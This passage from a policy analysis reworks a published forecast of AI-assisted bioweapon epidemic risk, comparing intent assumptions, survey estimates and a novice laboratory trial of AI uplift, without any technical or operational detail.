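Such a gap is possible because three-quarters of the implied attempts come from people with no science degree, who might spend their month of effort reading at home and making a few failed purchases. But the specialists' view of ricin is a guess, and ricin may be a poor guide to viruses. A government agency with access to closed investigations could probably narrow the range more than any further survey could.

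Intent can also change quickly, and a single yearly rate averages over those changes. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. But Covid-19 doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

### Reworking the forecast

The rounded values are enough to reproduce the main result. The table shows the number of able people in each group and how many attacks they would carry out per 1,000 years. A fifth of those attacks become epidemics. The totals use unrounded numbers.

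| Group | Able today | Able with AI | Attacks today | With AI, same intent | With AI, the model's higher intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,100 | 40,200 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Science graduates | 66,000 | 726,000 | 2.0 | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| Others | 66,000 | 660,000 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Total | 152,100 | 1,426,200 | 8.7 | 40.4 | 68.8 |
| Epidemic per year | | | 0.17% | 0.81% | 1.4% |

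AI's effect on ability alone raises the risk from 0.17% to 0.81%. The rest of the increase, to 1.4%, comes from the assumption that intent doubles among people without a PhD. Righetti argues that more people would try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. That is sensible, but no data support a doubling over, say, a 10% or fivefold increase.

The published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, are medians from a simulation that draws a value for each term from that term's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The median can differ from the product of the central values because the ranges have long upper tails and the model adds up three groups.

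The median of a total can be much larger than the sum of the medians. If two groups are each equally likely to carry out 1, 10 or 100 attacks, each has a median of 10, but the median for their total is 101, because at least one group carries out 100 attacks in five of the nine possible combinations. Righetti's results show the same pattern. The three groups' median chances of an attack are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, which add up to 0.5%, while the combined median is 1%. The summary's values are also rounded and differ slightly from those in the main text. For the two larger groups, the summary gives *O* as 33% and the main text gives 26%.

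A median can mislead decisions about safeguards, because most of the expected harm lies in the upper tail. If the uncertainty about today's risk is lognormal, as Righetti often assumes, a median of 0.15% and a range of 0.02% to 1.4% imply a mean of about 0.35%. The headline figures of 2,000 expected deaths a year before AI and 14,000 with it are also medians. By the same reasoning, the mean before AI would be about 8,000.

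### Why eleven times as many people bring seven times the risk

In the published results, AI increases the number of people capable of an attack about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold because the newly capable people are less likely to attack than those who were already capable.

The rounded values show the same pattern. PhDs make up 13% of able people today but account for 70% of the expected attacks, because their intent rate is ten times that of science graduates and 30 times that of everyone else. AI doubles the number of able PhDs and multiplies the other two groups by ten or eleven, so 98% of the newly able people have no PhD. The average intent rate among able people falls from 0.057 to 0.028 per million. The number of able people rises 9.4-fold, but because average intent halves, the risk rises only 4.7-fold. If intent among non-PhDs doubles, the average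 returns to 0.048 per million and the risk rises about eightfold.

Righetti also varied laboratory success and intent for science graduates. Raising laboratory success alone to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the intent rate alone to one per million left them below 33,000. Raising both pushed the total above 100,000. If more people intend an attack when their chances of success improve, a forecast that holds intent fixed while ability rises could therefore leave out most of the expected deaths.

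### Amodei's argument, and what PhDs' restraint can show

Amodei assumes the opposite about who wants to do harm. He argues that expertise usually goes with restraint, and that AI would break that link by giving expertise to people who lack restraint. The few experts who did attack became famous, such as Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of mailing the 2001 letters.

In January 2026 Amodei thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a bioweapon. Righetti's middle group consists of such people. Amodei thinks attacks probably won't come as soon as they become possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people and several years.

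The two views can be reconciled because Righetti's intent rate counts attempts to cause an epidemic rather than the desire for one. PhDs are more likely to know that such a weapon is an option and to think they would succeed. A physics graduate who would welcome an epidemic has little reason to spend a month on a plan with a 1% chance of working. PhDs could therefore want an epidemic less often than other people and still try to cause one more often.

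If confidence is the main reason for the PhDs' higher rate, an AI system that gives graduates the same confidence should move their rate towards the PhDs' rate, which would be a tenfold rise instead of a doubling. The table applies this and other assumptions to the same numbers of able people.

| Assumption about intent | Today | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's rates, unaffected by AI | 0.17% | 0.81% | 4.7-fold |
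| Righetti's rates, doubling for non-PhDs | 0.17% | 1.4% | 7.9-fold |
| Non-PhDs rise to the PhDs' 0.3 per million | 0.17% | 8.6% | 49-fold |
| Righetti's rates times ten, unaffected by AI | 1.7% | 8.1% | 4.7-fold |
| The appendix's 0.001 per million for everyone | 0.003% | 0.03% | 9.4-fold |

The appendix's rate puts the risk with AI below the main text's estimate of the risk without it. Even so, a 0.03% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people amounts to about 700 expected deaths a year.

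The usual reply to Amodei, that many people already have the training and almost none of them attack, is evidence only about trained people. The model can be used to estimate an upper limit on PhDs' intent from this record. If 20,000 PhDs had been able to attack throughout the past 40 years, the record would cover 800,000 person-years without a known release of a contagious virus. At an intent rate of four per million per year, the chance of seeing no release would be about 4%, so higher rates are unlikely.

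But the model's rate is 0.3 per million, far below that limit. At that rate, the same PhDs would have had about a 79% chance of producing no attack in 40 years. The record therefore rules out some of the survey's highest answers but can't distinguish Righetti's rate from one a hundred times lower. With Montague's much smaller count, it would rule out almost nothing.

### What other forecasters estimated

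Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own figures. Their median risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, slightly less than Righetti's. They had already read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Their answers also varied so widely that some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same term didn't overlap.

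The reviewers disagreed about intent in ways the medians don't show. Four suggested that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, for instance because they are better off, and two argued the opposite. One considered raising the estimate of intent in the AI scenario but decided that was too speculative, and two others made a similar point. Another expected the biggest jump in attempts to come from science graduates.

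A larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about any human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached several hypothetical levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase is similar to the model's, but it does not independently confirm the intent rate, because Righetti used the same survey as the fourth method.

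In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on such a test, according to Transformer. It was less clear whether a model that answers such questions well could help a novice do laboratory work.

### The novice laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which tested this directly. Righetti was one of the researchers. The novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus. They had the equipment and materials but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters off.

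In the AI group, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

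The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to measure the main effect precisely. Its results are compatible with a success rate in the AI group anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. At the top of that range, AI would have raised the success rate by about ten percentage points, which is the increase Righetti's AI scenario requires, though the trial's task was easier. Amodei cites internal tests suggesting that mid-2025 models perhaps doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The pooled estimate is compatible with a doubling but makes a tripling unlikely for this kind of work.

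Another study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used written, multiple-choice and coding tasks. These are much cheaper to repeat with each new model, but they don't test the hands-on work that most people in the laboratory failed at.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median predictions of 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists did worst, predicting 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

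The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the study found that AI made success five times as likely. Their median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they expected risk to grow much less than ability. Doubts about motive could explain this, but so could the fact that the question included laboratory accidents. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3% and didn't depend on novices' skills, the risk of a deliberate outbreak would have risen from 0.15% to 0.55%, nearly fourfold.

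The median forecast for actual repeats of the trial was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed near 6.6%, the gain from AI even in 2030 would be about four points, well short of the ten in Righetti's scenario. These forecasts could easily be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI systems' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, although the same forecasters had expected too much of AI in the laboratory.
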